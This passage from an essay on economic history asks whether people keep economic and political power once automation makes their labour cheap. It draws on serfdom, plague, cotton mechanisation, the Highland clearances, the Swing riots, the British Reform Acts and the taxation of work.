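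*ū* = *ũ* − [*γ*/(1 − *γ*)] × *G*

Coercion by one lord makes coercion easier for his neighbours, even if the lords have no agreement to return runaways, because it worsens what their workers can expect if they leave. Each unit of coercion elsewhere makes that prospect one unit worse if half of runaways end up with another coercive employer, and four units worse if four in five do.

A labour shortage raises the value of what a coerced worker produces (*Px*), because less output reaches the market and prices rise. It also raises what the worker could earn elsewhere (*ũ*), because free employers are short of workers too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that coercion increases if *Px* rises by more than *ũ*, and decreases if it rises by less. Suppose plague raises the value of a harvest from 10 to 13. If the wage in town rises from 4 to 5, the gap widens from 6 to 8 and lords use more force. If the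 wage rises from 4 to 9, the gap shrinks to 4 and they use less.

This is their answer to Brenner, who asked how the same labour shortage could have opposite results. In the West, they suggest, the plague mainly improved peasants' alternatives. In the East, towns were few and weak, and western demand kept the price of grain high. The point about towns has good support, but most of the growth in grain exports came long after the Black Death, and Poland may not have lost enough people to create a sudden shortage. The model also treats each employer as acting alone, so it leaves out the politics of passing a serfdom law.

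### Could AI increase coercion?

AI would lower both *Px* and *ũ*, and in the model, coercion depends on which falls further. A rich household might want a human servant even though a robot would be cheaper. Before AI, the servant's work might be worth 8 to the household, and she could earn 6 elsewhere. After AI, her work might be worth 5, and she could earn only 1 elsewhere. The gap doubles from 2 to 4, so the household has more reason to use force even though her work is worth less.

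Coercion already exists where labour is cheap. Raster cites an estimate by the UN's International Labour Organization that at least 27.6 million people were in forced labour in 2021. Many of them come from places where labour is abundant and jobs are scarce, which does not fit Domar's theory well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also mention an earlier finding that European colonisers were more likely to set up coercive institutions where the local population was dense.

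Broad automation would eventually shrink the danger of forced labour, because few jobs would still need a person. The model applies only where forced work is worth more than the worker's outside option plus the cost of getting her to make any effort. Below that point the employer wants no effort, so he spends nothing on coercion. People would be most exposed to forced labour during the transition, and in whatever work customers still wanted humans to do. They would also be exposed to force used for purposes other than getting work, which the model leaves out.

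### Forced labour in Bohemian villages

Testing Domar's idea requires places with the same laws but different amounts of labour. Klein and colleagues found them in Bohemia, updating earlier work by Klein and Ogilvie on the same villages. A 1757 tax register lists what serfs owed in 11,336 villages, over 95% of the country's total. The average village had about 13 households, which together owed their lord 27 days of human labour a week, or roughly two days per household. Many also had to bring horses or oxen.

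Bohemian serfs could not leave crowded villages for those with spare land without their lord's permission, and the law forbade them to divide or merge farms. Differences between villages in land per household therefore lasted for generations. Klein and colleagues compared villages while allowing for differences between estates. For the 5,199 villages that also had records from 1654, they used land per farm in that year to predict land per farm in 1757. This helps rule out a recent change that affected both the supply of land and the amount of forced labour.

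In villages with little land per household, a 10% increase in land went with almost 4% more forced human labour. The effect shrank as land per household rose and disappeared at about 17 hectares, but 95% of villages had less than that. When animals' work is counted too, the increase in forced labour was over 10% where land per household was scarcest, and above 5% in nearly 95% of villages.

Klein and Ogilvie think the effect faded because there was a physical limit to how much labour lords could force from serfs. Serfs in villages with a lot of land and few people needed most of their time to survive, so taking more of it for forced labour would have killed them. After the Thirty Years War, lords temporarily excused some badly depopulated villages from forced labour.

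Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The law required a household with a full farm to do more work than a cottager, and only full farms had to bring animals. Larger farms may therefore have owed more labour whether or not workers were scarce, just as larger flats have higher rents. The figures for human and animal labour seem to fit this explanation, because at low levels of land the labour grew almost exactly in proportion to it.

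Towns did not help the serfs in Bohemia. Villages closer to sizeable towns outside the lord's estate had more forced labour, and other kinds of town had no clear link with it. This is only weak evidence against Acemoglu and Wolitzky, because Bohemia had hardly any towns that could have sheltered a runaway. Apart from Prague, none had more than about 8,000 people, and townspeople often stopped serfs from competing with them in crafts. Lords could sell beer and grain in these towns, which may have made forced labour more profitable.

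The Bohemian villages with little land per household are closer to the situation that AI might create, because labour there was cheap. Lords took less forced labour from these villages, but that did not make the villagers free. Even in the 16% or so of all villages that owed no forced labour, people needed permission to leave and could be required to work for the lord at capped wages.

### Plague on Estonian estates

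Raster studied sudden labour shortages rather than lasting ones. Estonia had three great outbreaks of plague between 1601 and 1712, and the last killed more than half of the population. Losses ranged from nobody on some estates to everyone on others. Within the same county, none of the pre-outbreak conditions he could measure predicted which estates would suffer most in the last outbreak, including their soil, their distance from roads and how much labour their serfs already owed.

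He measured coercion from registers that listed what each household owed in labour, goods and money. Serfs owed a number of days of work each week for every *haken* of land, about six hectares. Because this is a rate per unit of land, it avoids the problem of large farms owing more simply because they were large. The table shows how much higher the rate was on an estate that had lost half of its people than on one in the same parish that had lost none:

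| Outbreak | Estates | Average days owed per haken each week | Extra days where half the people were gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1601–06 | 99 | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| 1657 | 240 | 24.1 | 0.4 |
| 1710–12 | 460 | 27.5 | 4.3 |
| 1710–12, using recorded deaths | 391 | 26.9 | 9.4 |

Most households had between a quarter and half a haken, so after 1710 a typical household owed between 7 and 14 days of work a week, shared among its members and any farmhands.

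The last row is the most convincing because it isolates the population loss caused by plague deaths, whereas the other rows include people who moved. It implies that losing half the population raised the rate by about a third, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anywhere from half a day to 18 days. The earlier outbreaks had effects of less than half a day. They cannot explain why the average rate more than tripled between the first two surveys, although the surveys cover different sets of estates. Scarce labour made coercion worse in Estonia, but coercion was already severe for some other reason.

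Raster thinks lords could respond to labour scarcity with force because serfs had nowhere to go. The lords spoke German, controlled the towns and returned one another's runaways, and an Estonian-speaking serf was easy to recognise. He reports that scarcity increased coercion more where serfs had fewer alternatives and lords faced less competition for workers, but his main results do not show how large the difference was.

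### Freedom without land

Estonia also shows that when landowners need serfdom less, freeing the serfs may not make them better off. The population had recovered from the plague by the 1770s and kept growing. In 1816 and 1819, more than forty years before serfdom ended in the rest of the Russian Empire, the landowners themselves abolished it but kept the land. Former serfs could now move, but a family that wanted a farm still had to work for the landowner in exchange, an arrangement that remained legal in the north until the 1850s. Landowners evicted many peasants, and Raster reports that historians generally think living standards fell for decades.

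This is roughly what Domar would predict. A lord who owns all the land in a crowded country does not need a law to make people work for him, because they need somewhere to live. But cheaper labour was only one possible reason for abolition. Serfs had revolted, some landowners had taken up Enlightenment ideas, and almost everyone agreed that farming needed reform. Landowners also still wanted labour, since they kept demanding it as rent.

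The right to move did have some value. According to police records from 1836 to 1851, people who moved went to estates that demanded an average of 2.3 fewer days of work per haken each week. Their freedom was useful because some landowners offered better terms than others, and there would have been no better terms to find if no landowner had wanted workers.

### The end of hand-picked cotton

Within about fifty years, planters in the American South went from preventing workers from leaving to letting them go. After slavery ended, many Black and poor white families worked as sharecroppers, farming a planter's land for part of the crop. When Black workers began leaving for northern factories during the First World War, local officials tried to stop them. Police pulled people off trains, and in 1916 the city of Macon, Georgia, set a licence fee of $25,000 for agents who recruited workers for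 northern employers.

The economic historians Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that planters also kept workers by looking after them, an arrangement they call paternalism. A planter might pay a loyal family's doctor, lend them money in winter, or speak to the sheriff when a son was in trouble. This was cheaper than paying high wages, and Black workers valued it because the law gave them so little protection. A worker who could get a pension or medical care from the government would need a planter less, so southern members of Congress resisted federal welfare programmes that would have reached farm workers. The Social Security Act of 1935 left those workers out.

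Machines then replaced the pickers, harvesting less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950, about half in 1960 and nearly all by 1970. The number of sharecroppers in the South fell from about 776,000 in 1930 to 121,000 in 1959. Planters had less reason to look after workers they no longer needed, or to stop the government from doing so. Alston and Ferrie think this helps explain why southern politicians stopped blocking the expansion of federal welfare in the 1960s.

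For some workers the change was brutal. In Fayette County, Tennessee, landowners evicted Black sharecroppers who registered to vote in 1960, and hundreds of people spent the winter in tents. In 1962, segregationists in New Orleans began giving Black families one-way bus tickets to northern cities. This was partly a stunt to embarrass northern liberals, but it would have horrified planters fifty years earlier. In the Mississippi Delta in 1967, doctors found severe malnutrition among the children of unemployed farm workers.

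Others were better off than before. Millions had already found better-paid work in cities. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 sent federal officials to register voters, and the share of Black adults in Mississippi who were registered rose from about 7% to about 60% in roughly two years. After the reports of hunger, Congress greatly expanded food stamps. Families that had depended on a planter's goodwill now had a legal claim to help, which the planter could not take away if they voted.

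Black southerners won the vote just as planters stopped needing their work, which counts against the claim that people must lose political power when their labour loses its value. However, mechanisation was only one of the causes. The civil rights movement had organised for decades, and the federal government had its own reasons to act, including the votes of Black people who had moved north. Alston and Ferrie's argument explains why planters resisted less than they once would have, but it doesn't explain the part the movement and the federal government played in defeating them.

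Cotton is also an imperfect model of automation. The economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev estimated that hand-picking declined mostly because of higher wages in other jobs, and less because of the machine. If they are right, many planters bought machines because their workers were leaving. These workers' labour had lost its value on the plantation but still had value in Chicago or Detroit, whereas broad automation would lower the value of labour everywhere.

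### From keeping people in to paying them to leave

Landlords in the Scottish Highlands changed their minds in the same way, but their tenants had fewer protections. In the late eighteenth century, many landlords moved tenants to small plots on the coast, where families burned seaweed to make kelp, an ingredient of soap and glass. The work was hard and badly paid, and the landlords took most of the profit. The landlords feared that their workers would emigrate, so they supported an 1803 law that was officially meant to protect passengers' health but made the voyage to North America much more expensive.

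The price of kelp collapsed after the Napoleonic Wars, when manufacturers could get cheaper substitutes. Sheep became worth more to the landlords than people were. Some landlords who had opposed emigration began paying for it, and evicted tenants who would not go. John Gordon of Cluny, who owned several islands in the Outer Hebrides, shipped more than 2,000 people to Canada between 1848 and 1851. Witnesses reported that his men forced some of the emigrants on board.

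The remaining tenants, known as crofters, eventually won protection without becoming any more useful to their landlords. In the early 1880s they refused to pay rent and fought with police. An 1884 reform gave many of them the vote, and candidates who supported them won several Highland seats the following year. In 1886 Parliament gave crofters secure tenure and set up a commission to fix fair rents. The effects of the vote and the unrest are hard to separate, but neither depended on demand for the crofters' labour.

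### Settlers who wanted land

Some settlers took land from people whose labour they had never needed. Patrick Wolfe, an Australian historian, argued in 2006 that settlers in Australia and North America mainly wanted land, and that the people living on it were in their way. Settlers killed some and drove others out. Governments later took children from their families and broke up shared land so that fewer people would have a claim to it.

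Wolfe pointed out that Americans defined race differently for Black and Native people. A person with any known African ancestor counted as Black, and the child of an enslaved woman was a slave, so slaveholders' property grew with every birth. Native Americans often had to prove enough Native ancestry, so intermarriage reduced the number who could claim land. These rules suited people who wanted more workers or fewer landowners.

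Both policies operated in Mississippi in the 1830s. Under a treaty of 1830, the Choctaw gave up their remaining land in the state, about 11 million acres, and the federal government moved most of them west. Many died on the way. Planters moved in to grow cotton, and the state's enslaved population grew from about 66,000 to 195,000 in ten years. The planters' demand for labour did not protect the Choctaw, because planters could buy enslaved people instead.

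Wolfe's contrast between land and labour oversimplifies what happened in some places. Cattle stations in northern Australia depended on Aboriginal stockmen for decades and paid them little or nothing. In 1966 a federal tribunal ruled that they should have equal wages from the end of 1968. Station owners then dismissed many of them and made their families leave, often from their ancestral land. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to the ruling and how much to helicopters and fences, which had already begun to replace stockmen.

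Carvalho considers the destruction of indigenous societies under colonialism the closest precedent for his worst case, in which elites "see no reason for the masses to exist". The comparison usefully shows what can happen to people whose work the powerful don't need. But the settlers were outsiders who mostly did not regard indigenous people as fellow citizens, and they wanted something they could get only by conquest. An AI company's owners would live under the same laws as everyone else, at least at first, and could buy most of what they wanted.

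### What separated release from expulsion

When owners stopped needing people's labour, they usually stopped spending money to hold them. Whether they then drove people out or merely ignored them depended largely on whether those people occupied land the owners wanted. A Highland landlord could not fill a valley with sheep while tenants were farming it, and settlers could not own land that the Choctaw still held. Mississippi planters also evicted sharecroppers whose plots they wanted to farm with machines.

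People did better if they had a legal right that a government would enforce against landowners, and the enforcement mattered more than the law itself. The Choctaw had treaties, but the federal government wanted the tribe gone. Highland tenants had no legal right to stay until 1886. Black southerners had been citizens since 1868, but this helped them little until the federal government was willing to send officials to Mississippi.

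People driven off the land needed somewhere to go. Expelled Highlanders could farm in Canada or work in Glasgow, and sharecroppers could find jobs in the American North. These places took them in partly because they wanted workers. After broad automation, people who lost their homes might find no demand for their labour anywhere, and other countries would have less reason to let them in.

These cases cannot show how often cheap labour leads to each result. Historians write more about evictions and massacres than about people whom landowners left alone, so expulsion may look more common than it was. No case isolates the effect of labour's value either, since race, conquest and the price of land also changed the outcome.

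### What the owners of AI would still want

Land could matter again if the AI economy grew large enough. Data centres and their power supplies take up little space today, but a machine economy that kept doubling in size would compete with people for land and energy. People who owned their homes could sell or lease them at high prices. Tenants would be more like the Highlanders, except that the rent could drive them out without forced evictions. Broad ownership of land would therefore protect people in a way that higher wages before automation would not.

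AI companies also want data about what people write, buy and do, but data gives people less leverage than work did. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, employers have to reward even a coerced worker, because they cannot simply order her to try hard. But a company can record where someone drives without any effort on her part. It can also do without any one person's data, which is worth little on its own. Experts who correct a model's mistakes do have to make an effort, and companies pay them for it, but this is ordinary work that AI may learn to do.

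Rulers would still want people not to rebel. The person in the earlier example produces 1 and needs 2 to live, so feeding him costs the ruler 1. If policing him would cost 3 when he is hungry and nothing when he is fed, a ruler who cares only about money will feed him. If AI surveillance cuts the cost of policing him to 0.5, the same ruler will let him go hungry. In a much richer economy this saving would be trivial and the ruler might not bother with it, but the person would then depend on the ruler's indifference to small sums.

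Votes can keep their value when work loses its value, because a machine cannot legally vote. In the American South, planters had long needed Black workers but kept them from voting. As governor of Alabama in 1963, George Wallace promised "segregation forever". By 1982, machines picked almost all of the state's cotton, but Black citizens were voting in large numbers. That year Wallace apologised, asked for their support and won a final term with many of their votes.

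## Whether rights last after bargaining power is gone

Black southerners won the vote just as planters stopped needing their work, but the fear about AI is that people will lose rights they already have once their labour is cheap. England is the closest test of this. Its workers gained from the labour shortage after the plague, lost much of that gain in the sixteenth century, and benefited little from the first decades of industrialisation. Historians can also track English wages, personal freedom and the vote separately, and the three often moved in different directions.

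### Fewer voters when wages were high

In 1429 the English Parliament took the county vote away from many ordinary people, even though labour was well paid at the time. A building labourer in southern England earned about four pence a day in the 1420s, and food was cheap. Before the statute, the people who attended the county court chose the county's two members of Parliament, though nobody knows how many poorer men took part. The statute limited the vote to residents with freehold land worth at least forty shillings a year. Parliament complained in the preamble that people "of small substance" were claiming an equal voice with knights and squires.

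A labourer who worked 250 days a year earned more than eighty shillings, twice the limit, but his wages did not count towards it. He could get a better deal from a farmer who was short of workers, but this gave him no influence over Parliament, where landowners sat.

The same law later let more people vote, because Parliament left the limit at forty shillings for four centuries while prices rose, so smaller and smaller holdings qualified. The historian Derek Hirst estimated that between 27% and 40% of adult men in England could vote by 1640. The estimate may be too high, but inflation clearly widened the county electorate while real wages were falling. By 1831 only about 12% of men could vote, and none of these changes tracked the value of labour.

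### How far wages fell in the sixteenth century

England's population grew from roughly 2.4 million in the 1520s to about 4.1 million in 1600. The best-known wage series, which Henry Phelps Brown and Sheila Hopkins compiled in the 1950s, compares building craftsmen's daily pay with the cost of a basket of food, drink, fuel and cloth. Craftsmen's pay doubled over the century, from sixpence to a shilling a day, but the cost of the basket rose more than fourfold, so their real pay fell by roughly half. In 1597, after several bad harvests, a day's work bought less than a third of what it had bought between 1450 and 1475.

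Real wages fall much less in Robert Allen's figures for London, because money wages there kept up better with prices. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf studied workers hired by the year, and argue that historians have overestimated how many days people worked in the Middle Ages and underestimated how many they worked later. If a labourer worked 150 days a year in 1450 and 250 in 1600, halving his daily pay would cut his yearly income by only about 17%. But he would be working two-thirds more days for a slightly worse living, which still suggests that his labour had become cheaper.

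### Freedom without bargaining power

Cheap labour did not bring serfdom back. The number of serfs, already small, kept falling, and in 1574 Elizabeth I began selling freedom to some of those on crown land. Royal courts also gave more protection to tenants whose rights came from the custom of the manor.

This protection was no use to people without land, whose numbers were growing. Alan Everitt estimated that labourers and their families made up between a quarter and a third of the rural population in the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries. By the end of the seventeenth century they may have been close to half. They were free to look for a better employer, but employers had plenty of other people to choose from.

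Parliament could also treat free people harshly. Under the Vagrancy Act of 1547, anyone fit to work who stayed idle for three days could be enslaved for two years to whoever reported him. The master could chain and beat him and feed him on bread and water. A slave who ran away became a slave for life, and one who ran away again could be hanged.

Hardly anyone used the act, so its text is weak evidence of how poor people were treated. Employers may have ignored it because hired labour was already too cheap for slaves to be worth guarding. Parliament gave a different reason when it repealed the act in 1550, saying the punishments were so extreme that people had not enforced them.

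The Statute of Artificers of 1563 lasted much longer. It required magistrates to set maximum wages every year and allowed them to make people without land or a trade work on farms. A worker who left before the end of his term could go to prison. The statute extended the approach of the medieval Statute of Labourers to a period when labour was generally cheap, but it may have been a response to a temporary shortage of workers. The historian Donald Woodward argued that the law was passed because influenza and other diseases had killed an unusual number of people in the late 1550s. Workers in England could still face criminal punishment for leaving a job early until 1875.

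The poor also gained public relief when their labour was close to its cheapest. After the terrible harvests of the 1590s and a small attempted rising in Oxfordshire, Parliament passed poor laws in 1598 and 1601 that made every parish tax its wealthier residents to support people who could not support themselves. Parish officials decided who deserved help and could be mean about it, but England now had a national system of relief that did not depend on private charity.

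Workers therefore kept most of their personal freedom after they had lost most of their bargaining power. This is only limited reassurance because, by Domar's reasoning, cheap labour left landowners with little reason to take that freedom away. A right that cost the powerful money would be a better test.

### More output for the same wages

Allen calculates that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12%. According to MIT's summary of research by Acemoglu and Johnson, real wages were largely flat from the late 1700s into the 1820s. Clark's wage series shows more growth, but few historians think workers got a proportionate share of the gains in those years.

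Handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth at home, did far worse than the average. They did well at first, because spinning machines had made yarn cheap and weavers scarce. But then the power loom arrived, and one loom could produce as much as 10 to 20 handloom weavers. According to Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?*, their average pay fell from 240 pence a week in 1806 to less than 100 in 1820. They had once earned about twice as much as factory workers, but by 1820 they earned 25% less.

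Hundreds of thousands of people nevertheless stayed in the trade. In 1820 there were still twice as many handloom weavers as cotton factory workers. According to MIT, weavers stayed because factories were not growing fast enough to employ them all, no other industry nearby was booming, and many of them hated factory discipline.

Some weavers turned to the law. Magistrates had mostly used their old powers over wages to hold pay down, but in principle they could also set a minimum. In 1812 weavers in Glasgow persuaded the courts that Scottish laws similar to the English statute of 1563 allowed this. Employers ignored the new rates, the weavers went on strike, and the authorities arrested the strike leaders. In 1813 Parliament repealed magistrates' power to set wages in both countries. In 1814 it also repealed the requirement to serve a seven-year apprenticeship before practising a trade, which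 skilled workers had been trying to enforce.

Parliament removed these protections, which had been law for 250 years, soon after workers tried to use them against employers. Almost none of the weavers could vote, and unions were illegal until 1824. In 1819, cavalry charged about 60,000 people who had gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, killing up to 18 in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre. Parliament then restricted public meetings. The weavers' experience suggests that a legal right is fragile when it costs powerful people money and its holders have neither votes nor bargaining power.

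### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers had even less say in politics, but they could still frighten people. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which separate grain from its husks. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, machine-breaking and other unrest followed across 45 counties over the following months. Many of the threatening letters that farmers received were signed by an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

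Threshing by hand had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let one worker do the work of five. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) examined whether the machines caused the riots. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for places that had the machines, and matched these to records of unrest in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one.

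This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as parishes with no heavy soil. Before 1830, unrest had been about as common on heavy soil as on other soil.

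The soil method implies that each recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, while the simple comparison implies roughly 0.35. The larger figure cannot be literally true, since only 3.5% of parishes had three or more riots. But the records missed most machines. Of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines, only 36 had advertised one. If the records missed about nine in ten machines everywhere, 6.5 riots per recorded machine would mean about 0.7 per actual machine, which is still a large effect.

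Workers who had somewhere else to go were less likely to riot. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth treat these two results as suggestive because they could not use the soil method for them. Broad automation by AI would leave people with few other places to look for work, so more of them might protest, though they wouldn't necessarily win.

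The army put down the Swing riots. Courts passed 252 death sentences, and the authorities carried out 19 of them and transported hundreds of people to Australia. But some farmers put their machines away for years afterwards.

### From riots to the Reform Act

The riots also affected an election. In March 1831 the House of Commons voted by 302 to 301 for a bill that would give more property owners the vote and move seats from nearly empty boroughs to growing industrial towns. The prime minister, Earl Grey, needed a larger majority and called an election, which became a referendum on the bill. Grey's Whigs and their Radical allies supported it, and most Tories opposed it.

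Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether people who had seen the riots up close were more likely to back reform. They counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies and compared the election of 1831 with earlier ones. They estimated the effect on the Whigs' share of seats in three ways:

| Method | Estimated effect on the Whig share |
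|---|---|
| Adjusting for earlier election results, local economy and type of constituency | 0.47 points per riot |
| Matching similar constituencies with and without riots | 11–16 points where there was more than one riot |
| Using travel time from Sevenoaks in Kent, where the riots began | 2.5 points per riot |

The Whig share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831. Aidt and Franck say the first estimate explains about half of this rise, but by their own figures the riots raised the share only to 48.1%, which is 38% of the rise. The third estimate is much larger and less secure. It assumes that distance from one village in Kent affected the vote only through the riots, and it becomes very imprecise when Aidt and Franck also adjust for latitude and longitude. All three methods pass an important check, however, because riots did not predict the 1830 result, which came before most of them.

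Members of Parliament seem to have reacted differently from voters. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831, which was won by a majority of one. After accounting for party, they found that rural riots had no clear influence on how members voted. Violence in towns had some influence, but petitions and peaceful meetings mattered more. Self-interest also mattered, since members were more likely to support the bill if their county would gain seats. The difference makes sense if riots mainly frighten people nearby, because many voters lived near the riots, while most members did not live in the constituencies they represented.

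The House of Lords still blocked reform until May 1832, when there was more unrest in the towns and the king promised to create new lords if necessary. The Reform Act then raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%. The main new voters were town householders whose property was worth £10 a year, and farmers who paid at least £50 in rent.

The farm labourers' riots had frightened people with property into sharing power with others who had property, but the labourers got nothing from the 1832 Reform Act. Some working men even lost out. In Preston, where almost all men had been able to vote, the Act preserved this right for existing voters but not for the next generation. In 1834 the new Parliament made poor relief much harsher, aiming to force able-bodied people who wanted help into workhouses.

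### The vote as a promise

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that a frightened elite gives people the vote instead of money because people cannot trust it to keep paying after the danger has passed. The vote is a more credible promise because it lets the poor majority set taxes itself.

In their model, the poor can revolt only in some years. Suppose a poor person earns *y* a year, and taxing the rich as heavily as possible would add *T*. The chance of a threat in any year is *q*, and people value next year's income at a fraction *β* of this year's. The three outcomes are worth the following to a poor person, expressed as a steady yearly income from the moment of threat:

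- With the vote, *y* + *T*.
- With payments only when the elite feels threatened, *y* + *T* × (1 − *β* + *βq*).
- After a revolution, *R*, which allows for the damage that the revolution does.

If *y* and *T* are both 10, *R* is 16 and *β* is 0.9, the result depends on how often the threat recurs:

| Chance of a threat each year | Payments under threat | Revolution | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11.9 | 16 | 20 |
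| 8 in 10 | 18.2 | 16 | 20 |

When the poor can rarely threaten revolution, they expect any payments to stop soon and would gain more from revolting, so the elite has to offer them the vote. When threats are frequent, the elite will have to keep paying, so the poor accept payments and the elite keeps control. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

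In cases in between, such as a threat that came one year in five, people who expected to gain the vote at the next threat would do better to take this year's money and wait than to revolt now. The elite could then delay reform. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) reports that Acemoglu and Robinson have since corrected their main result about when the elite extends the vote.

The model cannot be used to predict whether voters would keep their rights under AI, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away. Acemoglu and Robinson justify this by saying that people become hard to exclude once they have votes and parties. That may be true, but it is the claim that pessimists about AI doubt.

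In the model, the poor threaten the elite because they can seize the country's wealth, not because they can strike. Broad automation could give them more to gain from a revolt, since a few owners would hold more of that wealth. It could also provide the elite with machines that made a revolt hopeless. In that case *q* would fall to zero, and an elite that still had all the power would have no reason to offer the poor money or votes.

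### How well the theory fits 1832 and 1867

Acemoglu and Robinson quote Earl Grey as saying that the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". They date the remark to 1831, when he was introducing his reform bill, but he made it in November 1830, a few days after taking office. Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misinterpret Grey and that his statements do not support their theory.

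Even if Grey did fear revolution, the Act of 1832 fits the model poorly. Acemoglu and Robinson say that extending the vote is a credible promise to the poor only if it makes them the majority of voters. After 1832 most people still had no vote, and the poor soon received less help from the state. The Act looks more like an attempt to win over the middle class before it joined forces with the workers. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a model with a middle class could produce a gradual series of reforms.

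The Second Reform Act of 1867 is a better fit. In the 1850s Lord John Russell had proposed giving some workers the vote, but most members of Parliament saw no need. Then the economy turned down, reformers organised, and crowds clashed with police in Hyde Park in July 1866. A cholera epidemic also increased fears of unrest. The 1867 Act increased the electorate from about 1.4 million to 2.5 million, and many of the new voters were urban workers. But party competition could also explain much of this, and Carlisle notes in *On the Second Reform Act, 1867* that traditional accounts combine party politics and strong personalities with public pressure.

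As the theory predicts, the state eventually took more from the rich. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to almost 19% in 1927, but a world war and two further extensions of the vote came in between. Real wages were also rising by 1867, so this reform is also consistent with the view that power follows the value of labour.

The Chartists are harder for the theory to explain. From 1838 they built a mass movement of workers, including many handloom weavers, to demand the vote for all men. Their 1842 petition claimed more than three million signatures, and large strikes broke out that summer. The government refused every petition and sent in troops and special constables. It could therefore repress the movement instead of paying or reforming.

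Repression seems to have reassured investors, as reform did. Dasgupta and Ziblatt, in *How Did Britain Democratize?*, studied yields on British government bonds, which rise when lenders see more risk. Yields rose before the reforms of 1832, 1867 and 1884 and fell after them, but they also fell after the government suppressed Chartist agitation. Dasgupta and Ziblatt attribute the risk to political deadlock as well as unrest.

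Repression was also becoming easier. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* points out that theories about the threat of revolution leave out a large expansion of policing in the same period. London got a professional police force in 1829, and the rest of the country followed over the next three decades. The vote kept spreading after that, so better policing alone did not stop democracy. But the officers were working people with relatives in the crowds, and they were few compared with the population they policed.

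### How workers exposed to robots vote

Workers today can usually vote before a machine threatens their jobs, so the more useful evidence is about how they use that vote. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen studied the American presidential election of 2016. They estimated each local labour market's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries and how quickly those industries were adopting robots. Donald Trump gained more support in the more exposed places. Their estimates imply that he would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and therefore the election, if exposure to robots had not risen in the preceding years. Those states were so close that almost any influence could have decided them, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its importance.

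Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig found that voters in thirteen western European countries between 1999 and 2015 gave more support to the radical right if their likely occupations were more vulnerable to robots. Thomas Kurer's research suggests that the main cause is a sense of falling behind others, rather than poverty.

Jacobs's survey helps explain why larger welfare payments may not win such voters back. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for the money were the most supportive of both redistribution and dismantling existing political institutions. About a fifth of all workers said they would keep their jobs even if someone offered them 120% of their salary to stop.

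Workers who lose out to machines have therefore kept enough electoral power to help choose governments, but it is less clear that they have got what they wanted from those governments. Some have also supported politicians who are impatient with courts and other checks on power, and weaker checks could make it easier for a later government to ignore these workers.

### Cheap labour was still necessary

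In all these cases, the economy and the army still needed most people. English labourers were cheap in 1600 because there were so many of them, but no landowner could have brought in the harvest without them. The threshing machine took away winter work, but the same farmers still had to hire people in August. Caprettini and Voth find that the machines had no effect on summer unemployment. The soldiers who put down riots mostly came from poor families. Britain gave all men the vote only in 1918, after two years of conscription.

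A single occupation can come closer to being unnecessary than a whole population can. In the early 1970s British coal miners could cut off the country's electricity, and their strike in 1974 led to an election that removed the government. Ten years later the government had built up large stocks of coal and could burn more oil, and a year-long strike failed. Mines closed rapidly, and the last deep one shut in 2015. The miners had lost nearly all their leverage and much of their influence over economic policy, and many of their towns have stayed poor.

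Former miners could still vote, and enough of them and their relatives lived in closely fought constituencies for politicians to take an interest. From the late 1990s the government paid billions of pounds in compensation for lung disease and other injuries from mining. In 2024, after both main parties had courted these voters, a new Labour government handed over £1.5 billion from a reserve in the miners' pension fund, which raised the pensions of about 112,000 people by a third. Nobody needed the miners' labour any more, but the pension money was partly theirs already, and they were a small group in a country where tens of millions of other people still worked and paid taxes.

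## Whether governments still answer to citizens whose taxes they do not need

Governments in rich countries get much of their revenue by taxing people's work, and broad automation would shrink that revenue. In fiscal year 2025, the US federal government got about half of its revenue from individual income tax and another third from payroll taxes. Part of the income tax falls on dividends, capital gains and business profits, so taxes on work supplied roughly two-thirds of the total. In Germany, income tax and social security contributions make up about 65% of all tax revenue. In Britain, income tax and National Insurance, a tax on earnings, bring in a little over 40% of government revenue.

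Higher tax rates could not make up for a collapse in the labour share. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper on taxing AI, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing work, as a fraction of national output:

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, so 1 − *α* is the labour share, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut back on taxable work when taxes rise. If *ε* is 0.5, the limit is 46% of output when the labour share is 60%, but less than 10% of output when the labour share is 10%. The lower limit is well below what any rich country's government spends today.

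Governments would need other sources of revenue, such as taxes on capital or profits from companies they owned. Some governments already get most of their revenue from selling oil rather than from their citizens' earnings. Political scientists have argued for decades about how this affects citizens' political power.

### The bargain over taxes

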